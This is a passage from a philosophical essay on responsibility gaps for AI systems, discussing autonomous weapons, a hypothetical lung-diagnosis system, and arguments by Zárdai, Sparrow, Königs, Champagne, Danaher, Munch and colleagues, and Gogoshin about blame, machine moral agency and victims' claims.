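The first part of the argument concerns machines that lack the capacities of a moral agent. Zárdai describes a US patrol in Afghanistan expecting an ambush. Local people sent a child to tend livestock and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers could have treated the child as a combatant, but they held their fire and dispersed, and Zárdai thinks compassion probably played a part. To make such decisions, a machine would need values it could reflect on, feelings, and a sense that it had something to lose. A machine without these capacities can't be responsible for killing anyone. If its reasoning is also unlike ours, we may not understand it well enough to hold its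 makers or operators responsible either. Zárdai would still allow weapons that a human manages in real time, simple weapons their operators completely understand, and machines for work such as clearing mines.

The second part concerns machines that do have these capacities. They could feel pain and fear, and it would be cruel to make them only to fight, when human soldiers can have other purposes, such as supporting a family or starting a business after they leave the army. Zárdai calls such machines "slaves doomed to miserable lives". They also might not fight much better than people, since a machine with a human-like mind could get bored, panic or want to run away.

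The first part seems too strict if a machine without moral capacities would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Zárdai replies that machines which reason differently from us could behave unexpectedly. That risk is serious, but frightened soldiers are dangerous too, and an army would have to compare the two risks.

The second part assumes that a machine with all the other capacities would also be conscious, because Zárdai thinks abilities such as sharing someone's joy draw on felt experience. Semler would dispute this. The argument also depends on war being the machine's only purpose. Zárdai leaves open whether a machine could do military service as one part of a full life. That would answer the complaint about a barren existence, but an army would then have to recruit its machines rather than buy them.

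### Driving, medicine and office work

Zárdai's first part extends to some civilian machines, because it covers serious moral decisions in general, not just killing. Strictly applied, it could keep self-driving cars off the road even if they crashed less often than human drivers, since nobody completely understands the neural networks that steer them. This is hard to accept, because a car, unlike a weapon, is meant to avoid harming people, and we can judge how well it does so without asking whether it has values. The lung system could meet Zárdai's standard if a pathologist approved each report, but Matthias designed his example for places that have no pathologist. An agent that files invoices seldom makes a decision serious enough for the standard to apply.

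The second part is weaker away from the battlefield, because an artificial pathologist or clerk needn't fear for its life. But a lung system that was a full moral agent would read slides for as long as the clinic wanted, and might never do anything else. It might enjoy the work, as many pathologists do, but a pathologist can retire or change careers. The objection to making such a machine is therefore strongest where the work is dangerous or the machine can't leave it.

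### Responsible, but impossible to wrong

Sparrow and Zárdai assume that a machine fit to be held responsible would also be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Some disagree, including the philosopher Søvik, who holds that robots may deserve blame even though they can't feel.

Whether this is possible depends on what blame is for. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys the main accounts. Daniel Dennett thinks that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them behave better. Angela Smith and others see blame as a protest against the attitude that a wrong act expresses. Miranda Fricker thinks the purpose of blame is to produce remorse, which she describes as a "pained" perception of the wrong one has done. The table adds the retributivist view and shows what each account would require of a machine.

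| What blame is for | What the machine would need | Could it lack feelings? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving behaviour | To respond to praise and blame | Yes |
| Protesting against a wrong | To express an attitude that others can challenge | Probably |
| Producing remorse | To feel pain at what it did | No |
| Giving wrongdoers what they deserve | To suffer | No |

On the first two accounts, Sparrow's paradox may not arise. An army could blame a weapon for a massacre and then scrap it without killing anyone. But the victims' relatives would get less from this than from blaming a human offender, because the weapon would feel no remorse. On the last two accounts the paradox remains, and in general we would probably owe a machine more the more fully we could hold it responsible.

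Even a machine without feelings might have some claims on us. If the patient blamed the lung system for another system's mistake, this would seem unfair to the lung system. Dennett could reply that misplaced blame is merely useless, but that reply is harder to make for anyone who thinks blame must be deserved. Followers of Immanuel Kant would go further and say that any being that can act on moral reasons is a person, and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, whether or not it can suffer. On some accounts, a responsible machine could therefore have no claims at all, but it would be much less like a normal adult than the machine described in the closure claim.

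### Blaming a servant

If the lung system did have claims on the clinic, it might seem unfair to make it work there and then blame it for its mistakes. Zárdai counts an action as voluntary if the agent knows what it is doing and is free from coercion. On this account, praise requires voluntary action, but people can sometimes be to blame for what they do intentionally under pressure. If the lung system were a servant that could neither refuse orders nor leave, the uncomfortable result would be that it might be to blame for the slide it ignored, yet deserve no praise for the thousands it read carefully, because it had no choice about reading them.

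Whether the blame is fair depends on what the system couldn't refuse to do. If the clinic threatened to delete it for falling behind, and it could keep up only by ignoring bad slides, it acted under duress and the clinic is mainly to blame. If it could have asked for a new slide without penalty, its inability to leave the job is no excuse, because it could have treated the patient properly without leaving.

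Human slavery suggests a similar distinction. An enslaved coachman who works slowly doesn't wrong his owner, because he owes his owner no work. But if he carelessly runs over a child, the parents may blame him, since he owed the child as much care as any other driver did. Similarly, the patient could blame the lung system for its carelessness even if the clinic had no right to complain about its work. Engineers could avoid coercion by making the system want to serve, but this would again raise the question of whether its values were its own.

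Servitude would also make it harder for the system to repair harm it had caused. Gogoshin points out that many human wrongdoers are too disadvantaged to repair the harm they have done, and that others then blame them again for that failure. A machine with no money and no right to contact patients would be in the same position. It might owe the woman with the false diagnosis an apology and compensation, but it could give her neither without its owner's permission. To close the responsibility gap in practice, the clinic would have to give the system some property and freedom, which would make it less useful as a servant.

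### What is bad about a gap

These drawbacks might be acceptable if responsibility gaps were a great evil. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that they are. Many people worry that others will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs responds by imagining an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She can't control what the vehicle does, but she is still to blame because she was negligent. Königs concludes that a gap can plausibly arise only if the people involved took due care and meant no harm. Careless and malicious people can still expect blame, punishment and demands for compensation, so gaps don't remove any incentive to behave well.

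This is a good reply as long as we can tell who was careful. But an opaque machine can make carelessness hard to prove, and a company that knows this has less to fear. Better records and testing would help with this more than a machine with a conscience would, and the company could also try to shift blame onto such a machine.

Königs also considers Sparrow's claim that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. The usual rules for fighting justly are to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military gain, and to use the least harmful effective means. A weapon can comply with or break these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for it. Königs thinks that saving lives matters much more than expressing respect, and that an army could honour the dead in other ways, for example with a monument. He is right about saving lives,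 but a monument doesn't give the relatives the killer's reasons, which are among the things Sparrow thinks they are owed.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so Königs contradicts himself by accepting that gaps exist while denying that they are a problem. Königs anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he says that if the definition includes badness, his view is simply that there are no gaps. The disagreement about the definition therefore does little to settle whether the situations it describes are a problem.

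Champagne also argues that makers can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does. He says that if such a robot spontaneously killed people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. This is hard to believe, because Champagne himself accepts that training gives machines tendencies, and these two builders would presumably give their robots different ones.

### Gaps that might be welcome

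Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He calls a choice tragic when it is between moral claims that the person choosing can't reconcile. A doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. She might choose the younger patient because he probably has more years left, and still feel that she has failed the older one. Following Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict of desires. Someone who can't spend the summer in both Aruba and New York may go to Aruba and still regret missing New York.

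According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, but this is self-deception. They can accept responsibility, but then they may suffer from guilt, and others may blame them harshly for a choice that had no good answer. Or they can get someone else to choose, but this may only move the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine could do less harm, because the machine can take over the choice without suffering from it. We get this benefit only if we accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

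A full moral agent would remove this benefit, because it could regret letting the patient die. The hospital would then be treating it as Facebook treats its moderators. Danaher's argument is therefore also a reason not to give such machines moral capacities. But he doesn't claim that delegating is always right. He warns that people who delegate too readily may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and that designing these machines can itself involve tragic choices. His argument also doesn't apply to the lung system's carelessness, because ignoring a bad slide to save time isn't a tragic choice.

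In *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend some gaps without relying on tragic choices. They imagine a government that can use either human caseworkers or an AI system to decide who gets financial aid. Both make the same kinds of mistakes equally often, and some mistakes deny people money they are owed. If humans decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongdoing, which Munch and colleagues think is bad for those caseworkers even if it leads to no punishment or guilt.

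To show this, they ask you to imagine that your daughter Anna and someone called Dora have injured each other in a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself. The security footage is corrupted and neither of them remembers what happened, so nobody will ever know who attacked. You would still hope that it wasn't Anna. Munch and colleagues conclude that the government has some reason to choose the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

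The example is persuasive, but the reason is probably weak. A caseworker who makes an honest mistake despite taking care isn't a wrongdoer, so the AI system mainly protects careless or malicious caseworkers from becoming wrongdoers. The people who didn't get their money might question why the government was so concerned about those caseworkers.

Munch and colleagues add in a footnote that their argument would be unaffected if machines could be responsible too. But if responsibility for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, it could also be bad for a machine with its own interests. Making the AI system a full moral agent would then bring back the harm that the government avoided by replacing the caseworkers.

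### What victims would gain

Gogoshin identifies two main benefits of holding people responsible: people behave better, and wrongdoers repair the harm they have done. Gogoshin doubts that blame is the best way to improve behavior. The philosopher Bruce Waller gives the example of Toyota, which used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small faults until they became large ones. Toyota later began to welcome reports of faults and look for their causes in the whole process, and Waller says its cars became much more reliable. Gogoshin suggests a similar approach to AI. The people with a legitimate stake in a system should decide together whether to use it, knowing how often and how badly it fails, and then treat its mistakes as opportunities to improve it.

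This is probably a better way to prevent misread slides than blaming anyone, and it doesn't require a machine that is a moral agent. It is less suitable for deliberate wrongs. Massacring prisoners isn't the sort of mistake a factory can learn from, and nobody asks enemy soldiers whether they agree to a weapon being used against them.

Victims have more to gain from the second benefit. *Responsibility Gaps* notes that a gap can make it harder for them to get compensation, an apology or an explanation. They don't need a responsible machine to get compensation or to learn why the clinic used the lung system. But only the system could apologise as the one that ignored the slide, and try to justify what it did. This would matter a great deal to some patients.

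Closing a responsibility gap still seems a poor reason to build a full moral agent. Before the diagnosis, the patient would surely have preferred a system that ignored fewer bad slides to one that could apologise for ignoring hers. Most patients would never need an apology, but to provide one to those who did, forty clinics would have to use machines that could be unhappy and might be unable to leave. A better reason would be that moral understanding made the system more careful, which would benefit patients before anything went wrong. Its builders would have to show that simpler safeguards couldn't do the same.
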